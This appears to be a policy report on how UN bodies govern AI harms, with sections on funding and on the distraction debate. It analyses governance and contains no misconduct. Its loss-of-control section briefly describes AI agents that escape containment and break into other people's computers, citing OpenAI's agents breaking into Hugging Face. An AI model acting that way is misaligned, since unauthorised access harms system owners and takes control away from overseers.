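UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, and two partners surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. In some of those countries, one child in 25 reported that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) asks every government to extend its legal definition of child sexual abuse material to include all such material made with AI. It also asks platforms to stop these images from circulating instead of deleting them after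 a victim complains. UNICEF can advise a justice ministry on a new law, but parliaments decide whether to pass it.

The Human Rights Council, the UN's main political body on rights, also appoints an unpaid independent expert on the subject, called a Special Rapporteur. The current one, Ai Kihara-Hunt, plans to examine whether companies profit from designs that make abuse easier, according to Inter Press Service's *UN Special Rapporteur Urges the Protection of Children’s Rights* (2026).

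Eleven UN agencies, offices and experts, along with two outside organisations, signed ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025). They acknowledged that the child-rights treaties "do not directly address AI" and urged states to explicitly criminalise AI-generated abuse material. The number of signatories suggests wide concern, but also that no single body is accountable for the result. *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, from the child-rights group CRIN, argues that what needs to be done is already known and the challenge now is doing it.

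### The Convention against Cybercrime

A newer treaty, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, could add police cooperation across borders. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024, as Global Issues' *UN General Assembly adopts milestone cybercrime treaty* (2024) reported. Article 14 requires parties to criminalise making, sharing, seeking and possessing child sexual abuse material online. But the adopted text lets a state limit the offence to material showing "an existing person". A state that uses this option can leave wholly synthetic images legal, which is the opposite of what UNICEF wants.

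The UN Cybercrime Convention is not yet in force and will take effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, 96 countries had signed it and three had ratified it, and that the United States had done neither.

The three ratifications came from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. The entry *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records the conditions they attached. On 4 February 2026, the day UNICEF issued its appeal, Qatar rejected Articles 14, 15 and 16, which deal with child abuse material, grooming and the sharing of intimate images without consent, saying that they conflict with Islamic law, its own legislation and its social values. Qatar can still punish such conduct under its own law, but the treaty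 does not oblige it to. All three countries also opted out of the clause that allows disputes to go to the International Court of Justice.

Once the convention is in force, a conference of its parties will review how they carry it out. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which already trains national investigators, will be the conference's secretariat. States have not yet agreed on the conference's rules, mainly because they disagree about how much outside groups may take part.

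Some governments want to add AI offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention through a supplementary protocol, and delegates meet in January 2027 to consider negotiating one. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. China would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information using AI. Russia would cover the criminal use of AI, extremism, offences about historical content and a catch-all for other harmful acts online. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint. Britain wants proof that neither the convention nor any other international agreement already covers the conduct.

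Their caution seems right for most AI crime. Fraud using a cloned voice is still fraud, and the convention defines its offences without reference to any particular technology. Spreading false information with AI would be a new offence, but a government could easily use it against a journalist.

### AI surveillance

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty from 1966, prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Its parties report to the Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 experts. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. The Human Rights Council also reviews each UN member's human rights record about every five years. The United States did not attend its review in November 2025.

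The UN human rights office does research, advises governments and criticises them in public. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then its head, called for a moratorium on selling and using AI systems that seriously threaten human rights until governments had adequate safeguards. She also wanted governments to ban any AI application that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. The General Assembly applied the same test in March 2024 when it called for an end to the use of some AI systems. Neither call was binding. The resolution may have taken its wording from the office, although no published draft shows who introduced it.

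Surveillance is hard for the UN to restrain because governments carry out much of it themselves. They have no political reason to defend child abuse material, but they may well defend facial recognition as police work.

The Cybercrime Convention has articles on collecting traffic data in real time and intercepting the content of messages, with a separate article on safeguards. Russia's proposals would add more electronic surveillance and online undercover operations. The treaty helps police find people who abuse children, but it could also help police watch dissidents, depending on how each country applies the safeguards.

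### Job loss

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is older than the UN and, unusually, lets employers and workers vote alongside governments. It can adopt a convention by a two-thirds majority, without consensus, so a powerful government cannot block one alone.

In June 2026 the ILO's annual conference adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Co-op News' *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. The American delegate had said his government did not support a prescriptive binding convention in fast-changing parts of the economy, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO adopts historic binding international employment standards for platform workers*. The World Bank estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million platform workers.

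The convention covers pay, safety, social security and algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor and discipline workers. DLA Piper's *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy* notes that this is the ILO's first binding text on algorithmic management. If software closes a driver's account, the driver could demand that a person review the decision, once the driver's country has ratified the convention and put it into law.

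None of this protects a translator whose clients have switched to a chatbot. The closest ILO rules on job loss predate the technology. A 1964 convention commits states to policies that promote full employment, and a 1982 convention requires employers to consult workers' representatives before cutting jobs for economic or "technological" reasons. But the 1982 convention also allows firms to dismiss workers for operational needs, and fewer than 40 countries have ratified it. An employer who consults, gives notice and then replaces a department with AI would normally have complied.

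The ILO's broader work on AI and employment is not binding. ILO head Gilbert Houngbo presented a report on AI and decent work to the same conference, according to Digital Watch's *ILO chief calls for human-centred AI governance at labour conference*. Separate conclusions on AI in manufacturing were due to go before the ILO's Governing Body in November 2026, according to the trade union federation IndustriALL.

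### AI-assisted biological attack

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents for hostile purposes, "whatever their origin or method of production". The ban therefore applies equally to pathogens designed with AI. Parties must also prevent anyone on their territory from making such weapons.

Enforcement is much weaker than the ban. The convention has no inspectors, and its support unit in Geneva has a few officials. States agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and outbreaks, but many do not send them. Talks on a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system.

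The Security Council has more power. Resolution 1540, from 2004, obliges every state to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and a Council committee receives reports on what states have done. The Council can also investigate a complaint that a country has broken the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, unless a permanent member vetoes it. The Secretary-General can send experts after an alleged attack. The World Health Organization helps countries detect and contain outbreaks, whatever their cause.

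All of these bodies deal with weapons, the people who seek them or the disease. No UN body is responsible for checking before release whether an AI model would help an amateur make a pathogen. A state could interpret its duties under the convention or resolution 1540 to include such checks, but neither text mentions AI models.

### Loss of control

Neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue can require a developer to report an incident, give testers access or shut down a system. The UN's technology office, which supports both, has no power over companies either. On AI, the Security Council has only its meetings and an informal expert group.

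The Cybercrime Convention probably doesn't cover an accident caused by a badly contained AI agent, however much damage it does. Agents that escape may break into other people's computers, but Article 7 covers illegal access only "when committed intentionally". When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, prosecutors applying that wording would have needed to find a person who meant it to happen. The convention also provides for companies to be liable, but only if one of its offences has taken place.

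*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists what the UN system had done on AI by November 2025: advisory bodies, meetings, reports, resolutions, guidance and assessment tools. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want a framework centred on the UN, but their report, written for a China-based forum, also notes China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. If governments gave that organisation powers over frontier models, it might become responsible for loss of control over AI before any UN body did.

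Loss of control therefore has no permanent UN home beyond scientific assessment and dialogue.

### The five harms compared

| Harm | Main UN bodies | Main instruments | Reporting duty | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated child abuse material | UNICEF, Committee on the Rights of the Child, Special Rapporteur, UNODC | Optional Protocol (binding); Cybercrime Convention (not in force) | Parties report to the Committee | Advice and training; national police enforce |
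| AI surveillance | Human rights office, Human Rights Council, Human Rights Committee | Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (binding) | Parties report to the Human Rights Committee | Public findings and recommendations |
| Job loss | ILO | Conventions on employment policy and dismissal (bind states that ratify them) | Parties report to the ILO | Complaints procedures, public criticism, advice |
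| AI-assisted biological attack | Biological Weapons Convention's meetings and support unit, Security Council, World Health Organization | The convention and resolution 1540 (both binding) | Yearly declarations, often missing; reports under resolution 1540 | Investigation and sanctions, subject to the veto |
| Loss of control | Scientific Panel, Global Dialogue | None specific to it | None | None, unless the Security Council finds a threat to peace |

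The first four harms have a binding instrument because governments negotiated one for an older problem, and broad wording made it easy to apply to AI. The phrases "whatever their origin", from 1972, and "by whatever means", from 2000, both cover what people now do with language models.

Existing bodies can also start work sooner. The Committee on the Rights of the Child can ask a government about deepfakes when that government's next report is due, without a new resolution. By contrast, the resolution creating the Scientific Panel came 16 months after the first draft of the Global Digital Compact proposed the panel.

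Existing treaties have the same weaknesses when they are applied to AI harms. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors, so it has none for AI-assisted weapons. The ILO's rules on dismissal still bind few countries, as they did in 2020.

### UNESCO's Recommendation as a test

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, took a broader approach. In November 2021 its member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text about human rights, fairness, transparency and human oversight. The Recommendation is people-centred, though it is not based on the concept of human security. It says that states should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

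To help countries put this into practice, UNESCO launched the Readiness Assessment Methodology in December 2022. A national team answers a long set of questions about laws, institutions, skills, infrastructure and social conditions, consults people affected, and publishes a report with recommendations. According to UNESCO, member states had asked for a tool that would show them how ready they were.

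Chile was the first country to complete the assessment, in under a year, through a consultancy that UNESCO hired. The Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial reported that about 50 countries were using the method when Chile's report was out and several others were still to come. By 2025 UNESCO had "worked with nearly 60 countries", as quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Both figures count countries where work was under way, so the number of completed assessments is lower.

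The work reaches governments. India's assessment, published in February 2026, drew on consultations with more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) summarises Cambodia's assessment, which found that the country had no finished AI strategy and that responsibility was scattered among institutions.

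There is much less evidence that the assessments have made anyone safer. Chile's government updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress in May 2024, after its assessment. But it had already published a policy in 2021, and legislators in many countries were drafting AI laws by 2024, so the assessment may have shaped the details without causing the change. Governments volunteer for assessments, and those that do are probably already more interested in AI rules. A fair test would compare them with similar countries that had no assessment, using outcomes such as complaints resolved or harmful systems withdrawn.

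UNDP runs a parallel programme of national assessments, which makes that comparison harder because a country without a UNESCO report may have one from UNDP. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (UNDP, 2026) draws on 26 assessments completed since 2024, with ten more under way.

The country reports also differ in emphasis from the 2021 Recommendation. The Recommendation contains prohibitions, while India's assessment examined governance, workforce readiness and infrastructure. A ministry can improve in all three areas while still running a mass surveillance system. "Readiness" is closer to the development framing than to human security, and an invited UN agency can discuss it more easily with its host.

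### Framing, institutions or interests?

The framing of a harm does not reliably predict how much protection it gets. One possible explanation for the pattern in the table is that human security harms do better because diplomats can picture the victims, and the many bodies working on child abuse material fit this. But a biological attack could kill millions, and states have had a treaty against such weapons for more than fifty years. Job loss is an everyday harm with its own agency, yet no binding rule deals with job loss from AI.

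Existing institutions are a much better predictor of which harms have a UN body responsible for them, since the four older problems have one and the new problem does not. This explanation is partly circular, because somebody had to want those institutions before they could exist. For example, states could agree on the Biological Weapons Convention partly because the United States had already given up its own programme in 1969.

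The interests of powerful states and companies best explain the last column of the table. UN bodies have the least power where it would constrain a major government or its leading firms, as with surveillance, biological inspections and frontier AI. Convention No. 193 is a counterexample, since it passed despite American objections and places duties on large platform companies. However, governments give up little by voting to adopt a convention, and this one binds only those that ratify it.

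Five cases cannot separate these explanations, but some future events could:

- States could be offered a small office for voluntary reports of loss-of-control incidents, inside an agency that already exists. If they accept it readily, the lack of an institution was probably the main obstacle. If the United States or leading developers fight even that, interests matter more.
- A sponsor could propose the same testing rule twice, first as protection from uncontrollable AI and later as protection for hospital patients and bank customers. If the second version wins over governments that refused the first, framing has an effect of its own.
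- Ratifications of Convention No. 193 will show whether countries that are home to large platforms accept binding rules on their companies, or only countries where the drivers work.
- Negotiating records that name the government behind each deletion would show who removes which powers.

The proposed cybercrime protocol would be a poor test. States might add AI offences to it because a treaty was available to amend, or because China and Russia wanted those offences and had the votes.

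## Who pays for the UN's work on AI

The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without giving them budgets of their own. They rely on existing UN staff and outside donations, so they come close to lacking the staff to carry out their mandates.

### How a mandate becomes money

The UN's regular budget comes from dues that the Assembly sets for all members, mostly according to the size of their economies. For 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22 percent of the total and China about 20 percent, while the smallest payers owe 0.001 percent each. Governments, companies and foundations also make voluntary contributions. They may earmark a gift, which means the UN can spend it only on the project or post they have chosen.

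Rule 153 of the Assembly's rules requires the Secretary-General to estimate what a draft resolution would cost the regular budget before states adopt it. The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), a small group of budget specialists, reviews the estimate and often recommends less. The Fifth Committee, where every member state has a seat, then negotiates the amount.

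The United Nations issued a cost estimate, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), on 12 November 2024, six days after the First Committee approved the draft resolution on military AI. According to a United Nations press summary, five disarmament decisions, including the one on military AI, would cost nearly $800,000 for 2025.

Another of the five set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. In its text on the panel, the Fifth Committee asked officials to make every effort to "absorb" $9,500 for experts, $5,900 for contractual services and $46,000 for information technology, which means finding the money in an existing budget by delaying or dropping something else. World leaders had called nuclear war a possible existential threat in the Pact for the Future that September, but delegates still negotiated over the study's $61,400.

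### The request for the Global Digital Compact

The Compact, which promised both the Panel and the Dialogue, went through the same procedure. The day before the summit adopted the Pact, the Secretariat warned states that 16 paragraphs would need resources, including five in the Compact, according to ACABQ's *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). Officials later asked for $8,474,000 for 2025, including $3,290,400 for the Compact. The United States would pay about $724,000 of the Compact amount, and each of the smallest payers about $33.

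Most of the argument was about staff. The Secretariat wanted ten new posts to establish the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Amandeep Singh Gill now heads. It also wanted the regular budget to take over six posts that voluntary contributions had been paying for. ACABQ supported moving the six posts to the regular budget but opposed creating the ten new ones. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* reports that the specialists thought the six would be enough at first, and wanted the UN to map out the office's coordinating functions before expanding it.

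The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future* records the December 2024 debate, chaired by Egriselda González López of El Salvador, who later co-chaired the first Global Dialogue. The British delegate regretted the cuts that ACABQ had recommended, and the American delegate supported the Pact and its annexes. Fourteen months later, under a different president, the United States voted against the Panel's members.

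The $3.3 million requested for the Compact can be compared with other requests before the committee that day, which were for the same year and at the same stage. Decisions by the Human Rights Council would cost $19.2 million, cooperation on international taxation almost $6 million, and work on illicit financial flows $1.3 million. The Compact money was for digital cooperation in general, so the part for AI was smaller. It was an ordinary request for a new subject, and nothing in it suggests that the UN was budgeting for an existential risk.

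The following year, Guterres asked for additional resources for the digital office and regular budget funding for a special envoy for future generations, in the foreword to the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025). *Our Common Agenda* had proposed the envoy, which is probably the budget item closest to the long-term concerns behind existential risk.

### A Panel "within existing resources"

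In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on staff from across the UN system. Budget specialists have complained for decades about this kind of phrase because it settles a budget question outside the committee responsible for the budget. But it helps a resolution's sponsors, because a government that dislikes a new body finds it harder to object when the body adds nothing to its dues.

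The Assembly also encouraged states, companies and foundations to support both bodies with voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. It kept the Dialogue cheap by holding it alongside existing conferences, for no more than two days a year. Travel for delegates from developing countries depends on donors. In September 2026, the leaders of the Dialogue's safety session were still asking for a trust fund to pay for this travel, so donations had presumably fallen short.

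On the last page of the Panel's first report, the United Nations lists 21 people in the Panel's secretariat. Nine are from the digital office, including Gill, and two of the nine worked on fundraising and logistics. Three editors came from the United Nations University, and nine rapporteurs came from five other parts of the UN system, including UNESCO and the human rights office. The editors report to the Panel on content, a rule meant to protect its scientific independence.

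The same page acknowledges four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. According to the page, the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities" without them. The list does not separate cash from contributions in kind, such as staff time or a venue. It also gives no amounts, so readers cannot tell whether one donor provided nearly all the support.

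Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* argues that the Panel needs predictable resources if people are to trust it. Funding the Panel through dues would spread the cost over all members, so no single donor could threaten to withdraw funding from the Panel alone. But the United States would then be the largest contributor to a body it voted against, and it could demand cuts in every budget negotiation. Voluntary funding avoids that dispute, but it requires the Panel's staff to look for donors, who may lose interest.

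The Panel's future is also uncertain. Its members serve until early 2029, but the Assembly may reconsider the terms of both bodies in its 2027–28 session, so a donor asked for a five-year gift would have reason to wait.

AI harms that an existing UN body already covers are in a better position for funding. The 2025 regular budget included $258.2 million for human rights, $27.8 million for work on drugs and crime, and $19.1 million for disarmament. Only a small part of this can have gone to AI, but a human rights officer can take up facial recognition without asking the Assembly for a new post. The budget has no section for frontier AI, so anyone at the UN who wants to work on loss of control has to look mainly to the digital office or to donors.

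### How the cash shortage matters

"Existing resources" have been shrinking. The Assembly can approve a budget, but the UN can spend only what members pay, and many pay late or not at all. The United States owes the most.

At the start of 2024, members owed the UN $859 million, and the regular budget had a cash deficit of $405 million. Officials borrowed from the UN's reserves and from the accounts of closed war crimes tribunals, but the UN still almost ran out of cash that December. In 2025 officials restricted hiring and aimed to withhold about $600 million of planned spending, roughly 17 percent.

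A UN rule makes this worse by requiring the organization to credit any underspending against members' later dues, even if it underspent because the cash never arrived. Such credits were set to reduce the 2026 dues by $299 million, and Guterres asked members to suspend the credits.

The Secretary-General first proposed a budget of $3.71 billion for 2026. A revised proposal lowered this to $3.24 billion, with 11,594 posts, which was 15.1 percent less money and 18.8 percent fewer posts than in 2025. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* describes nearly three months of talks, with heated arguments over staff cuts and money for new priorities. The General Assembly approved $3.45 billion on 30 December 2025 (UN News, *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026*, 2025), about a tenth less than the 2025 appropriation.

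A month later Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". Franczak and Abrar (2026), in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, note that development aid was falling sharply at the same time. The governments most likely to make up for missing dues with donations were therefore cutting their donations too.

It is hard to say how much this affected the Panel. Its members met in person only once before their first report, which could be due to a shortage of travel money or to their tight schedule. The digital office was more clearly affected, because it took on two new bodies in a year when the Secretariat was losing posts.

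### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The largest sum in any UN document on AI is for capacity-building. In July 2025, Guterres answered the Compact's request for voluntary financing options with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which suggested a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. That is at least ten times the $100 million fund in an early draft of the Compact.

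His staff sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0), with unreliable electricity and hardly any specialists, to "AI developers" (tier 4). The fund would help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Each would get a basic level of skills, computing power, data and models, plus a national strategy. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

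Governments and philanthropies would provide the core of the money. Guterres added several less usual sources:

- **Technology platforms** could donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year this way would take $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate and $10 trillion at the lower one. The report compares this to a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. Governments impose the ticket charge, however, while a platform could simply decline to take part.
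- **Bonds** would let the fund spend future donations now. Donor governments would make binding pledges over 10 to 20 years, investors would buy bonds backed by those pledges, and the donors' payments would later repay the investors. This has worked for vaccines, whose benefits can last a lifetime. AI chips go out of date in a few years, so donors could still be paying for equipment that nobody uses.
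- **Debt swaps** would cancel part of a country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI. This frees money only if the country was actually going to repay the debt. Otherwise it gains an obligation to spend and no cash to spend.
- **Gifts in kind** could include computing time and training. Companies might charge only their costs, or less than the market price, "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools".

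The last of these is explicit about motive. A cloud company that gives a health ministry free computing time may be helping patients and also gaining a customer that will find it expensive to switch providers. The proposal includes some protection, since independent experts would assess projects and an advisory group would guard against undue commercial influence.

The report presents the fund as a development measure and does not mention human security, catastrophe or loss of control. It treats laws on discrimination, privacy and redress mainly as a task for countries on their way to tier 3, while the fund would concentrate on tiers 0 and 1. But it also says that basic capacity should equip legislators and regulators to write guidelines for industry based on risk and human rights. A well-run fund could therefore pay for some protection, but the proposal reserves no share for it.

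Other money had already been announced. An AI summit for Africa resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion fund, and the European Union launched a 200 billion euro investment programme. Guterres's staff warned that several such announcements had no clear source of funds. They calculated that 48 vulnerable countries might get nothing from recently announced international, regional and philanthropic funding, even if the African fund reached the whole continent.

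The UN's progress tracker for the Compact marks the financing milestone as completed on its *Objective 5.9* page. The milestone was to submit a report, so its completion doesn't show whether anyone has put money into a fund. Sixteen months after the report came out, participants at the Bridgetown summit were still calling for more investment in AI capacity in the global South.

They also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. Xinhua mentioned no sum or pledge for these pools in its account of the summit. The cost would depend almost entirely on how much computing power participants consider basic. If a chip costs $30,000, a pool of 1,000 chips costs $30 million, not including the building, electricity or engineers. A pool of that size would be useful to university researchers across a region, but it would be tiny compared with what a frontier developer owns.

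### The UN Trust Fund for Human Security

The Japanese government and the UN Secretariat set up the UN Trust Fund for Human Security in 1999. Japan has provided most of the money. By about 2020 it had given nearly 50 billion yen, which supported roughly 250 projects in close to 100 countries and territories. In a typical project, several UN agencies work together in one area on connected problems, such as hunger, disease and displacement after a war. In its 2012 resolution on human security, the General Assembly invited other states to contribute to the fund and said that projects need the consent of the country where they take place.

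Nearly all of those projects predate the public debate over AI. The fund could plausibly support some AI work, such as a project in which a health agency, a children's agency and a telecommunications agency help one district deal with online fraud and sexualised deepfakes. But when Guterres's staff discussed existing UN funds that might support AI capacity, they named the Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund but not the one for human security. Japan supported the Scientific Panel in its own name.

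Human security has its own budget, but the best-known UN spending on AI comes from outside it. This fits Gasper and Gómez's observation about specialists who do human security work without using its vocabulary.

### Money for catastrophic risk outside the UN

Governments that worry about frontier AI have mostly funded their own institutes. Britain's 2025 Spending Review gave its AI Security Institute £240 million (about $325 million at the time), according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Over three or four years, that is £60 million to £80 million a year, more than twenty times what the UN Secretariat requested for the whole Global Digital Compact in 2025.

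The institute's money came out of a £2 billion budget for a plan on AI opportunities. A unit to support "national AI champions" was to get up to £500 million, twice as much as the institute, so even a government that leads on AI safety was spending more on developing the technology.

Other institutes have less funding. In 2024, Canada announced 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its institute, and the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute.

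Philanthropists have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risk, but they also fund other work on AI. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research in early 2025. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year programme of $500 million on AI and subjects such as work, education and democracy. Most of the programme concerns human security, though the foundations do not use that term.

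### The figures side by side

| Purpose | Amount | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget, all subjects | $3.45 billion | 2026 | Approved |
| Global Digital Compact | $3.3 million | 2025 | Requested |
| Five disarmament decisions, one on military AI | Nearly $0.8 million | 2025 | Requested |
| Scientific Panel, from four donors | No amounts in its report | 2026 | Received, in cash and in kind |
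| Global Fund for AI | $1–3 billion | Initial commitment | Proposed in 2025 |
| African AI fund | $60 billion | Not specified | Announced in 2025 |
| Regional computing pools | No sum in Xinhua's account | Not specified | Proposed in 2026 |
| Trust Fund for Human Security | Nearly ¥50 billion | 1999 to about 2020 | Given by Japan |
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million | Several years | Allocated in 2025 |
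| Canadian institute | C$50 million | Five years | Announced in 2024 |
| US institute | Up to $10 million | 2024 | Appropriated |
| Open Philanthropy's call for research | About $40 million | 2025 | Offered |
| Humanity AI | $500 million | Five years | Pledged |

Very few of these rows can fairly be compared. The proposed AI fund is much larger than the British institute's allocation, but it was only an idea in a report, while the institute has staff and laboratories. Hardware for dozens of countries costs more than salaries for a few hundred specialists, so a larger sum for capacity does not mean that capacity is a higher priority. The yen figure covers two decades and every kind of threat to human security. The Panel reviews research that others have paid for, which costs less than testing models.

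The British, Canadian and American institutes do similar work, so their budgets are roughly comparable after allowing for the different periods they cover. Among the UN figures here, only the requests that the Fifth Committee heard in December 2024 share the same year, currency and budget stage.

### Do budgets reveal a framing?

By 2025, national governments, mainly in rich countries, were funding work on testing frontier models. At the UN, the largest sum was for AI framed as a development issue, and it had only been proposed. The UN's regular budget had no line for AI under either human security or existential risk.

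This spending doesn't show what donors believe. Britain may fund its institute because ministers fear losing control of AI, because they want influence over American companies, or because the same specialists are useful against hackers. When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it also announced a team to work on criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child abuse. Some of the money that appears to be for catastrophic risk therefore pays for protecting children, but outsiders can't tell how much.

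The Panel's donors are just as hard to classify. Spain helped negotiate the resolution that created the Panel, and may simply want it to succeed. Japan has funded human security work for 25 years, but it also started the Hiroshima process on advanced AI. The Omidyar Network supports work on democracy and labour, yet the report it helped fund warns that reliable methods of controlling autonomous AI are lacking.

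Wording could still affect what donors fund, even if the effect doesn't show in the totals. If Germany had earmarked its gift for a brief on child safety, or Spain for one on AI agents, that would be fairly direct evidence that a donor was choosing among harms. Resolution 79/325 already requires contributions to be public. Publishing the amounts and any earmarks, as well as donors' names, would let people check whether this happens.

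## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

The UN has little money and few staff for AI, so work on one danger could come at the expense of another. Critics of extinction warnings argue that this is already happening in AI policy generally. Their claim, known as the displacement or distraction argument, has four steps:

1. Officials, journalists and voters can attend to only so many problems at once.
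2. Warnings about extinction are dramatic, so they take a large share of the attention that AI gets.
3. Officials therefore neglect the harms that AI already causes.
4. AI companies benefit, because rules for imagined future systems cost them less than rules for the products they sell now.

The fourth step isn't needed for displacement to occur. Critics include it to explain why companies would encourage such warnings.

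### Who makes the argument, and why

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of the argument from the press. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* said that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of technologists dominate debates on regulation. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru considered such talk a diversion by people who were also investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted officials to focus on known problems, such as misinformation, biased data and lost privacy.

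Some critics of the extinction framing also find a list of immediate harms inadequate. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers, but argues that neither framing captures what AI may do to the global South. It asks whose livelihood is at stake when wealthy countries call extinction the most important risk.

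The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch has made one of the more detailed cases that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to multiplying a small probability of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, because the product outweighs any present violation of rights. They also argue that companies can fund research on extinction and look responsible without any threat to their business, since their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it escapes control.

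The objection to multiplication applies only where officials reason that way, and there is no sign of this in the General Assembly's texts. Even the Pact for the Future, which mentions existential risks, ranks poverty first. The point about profits is stronger, but it depends on the remedy. Stanciuc reported that in September 2026 Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI. Licences would cost the largest developers money, though they might also keep out smaller competitors.

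Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have used speculative existential risks and a supposed arms race to set their own standards for how much danger is acceptable. Officials could pay plenty of attention to AI and still let companies set these standards.

### Testing each causal step

Swoboda's team, mostly philosophers, divided the argument into four alleged effects of extinction talk. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

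| Alleged effect | What Swoboda and colleagues reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate policy debates | They are prominent, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who played risks down |
| Companies steer debate towards the future | There is little evidence of this; in 2024 Google took an image generator offline over inaccurate and biased pictures |
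| Politicians legislate for the future | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They add that attention is not always zero-sum, because a debate about one large risk can lead people to consider others. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased and toxic material from training data, for example, may do little to prevent an existential catastrophe. But they find the claims of distraction largely unsupported.

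This leaves the critics' case unproven but does not refute it. Most of the evidence is American, and one example could also support the critics. California's legislators spent much of a session on the bill that the governor vetoed, and critics say that talk of extinction takes up legislative time. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyses six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and argues that promises about AI obscured present harms more than warnings did. She finds three dominant ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it. Sam Altman spoke of tools that might one day help with climate change and cancer, and senators repeated such hopes with fewer caveats. Leach gives examples instead of counts,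 so her study can't show how much time each idea took. If promises also obscure present harms more than warnings do at the UN, the development framing would be a more likely cause of neglect than talk of extinction.

### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

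Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

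The table gives the estimated effects of the existential headlines, in scale points. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

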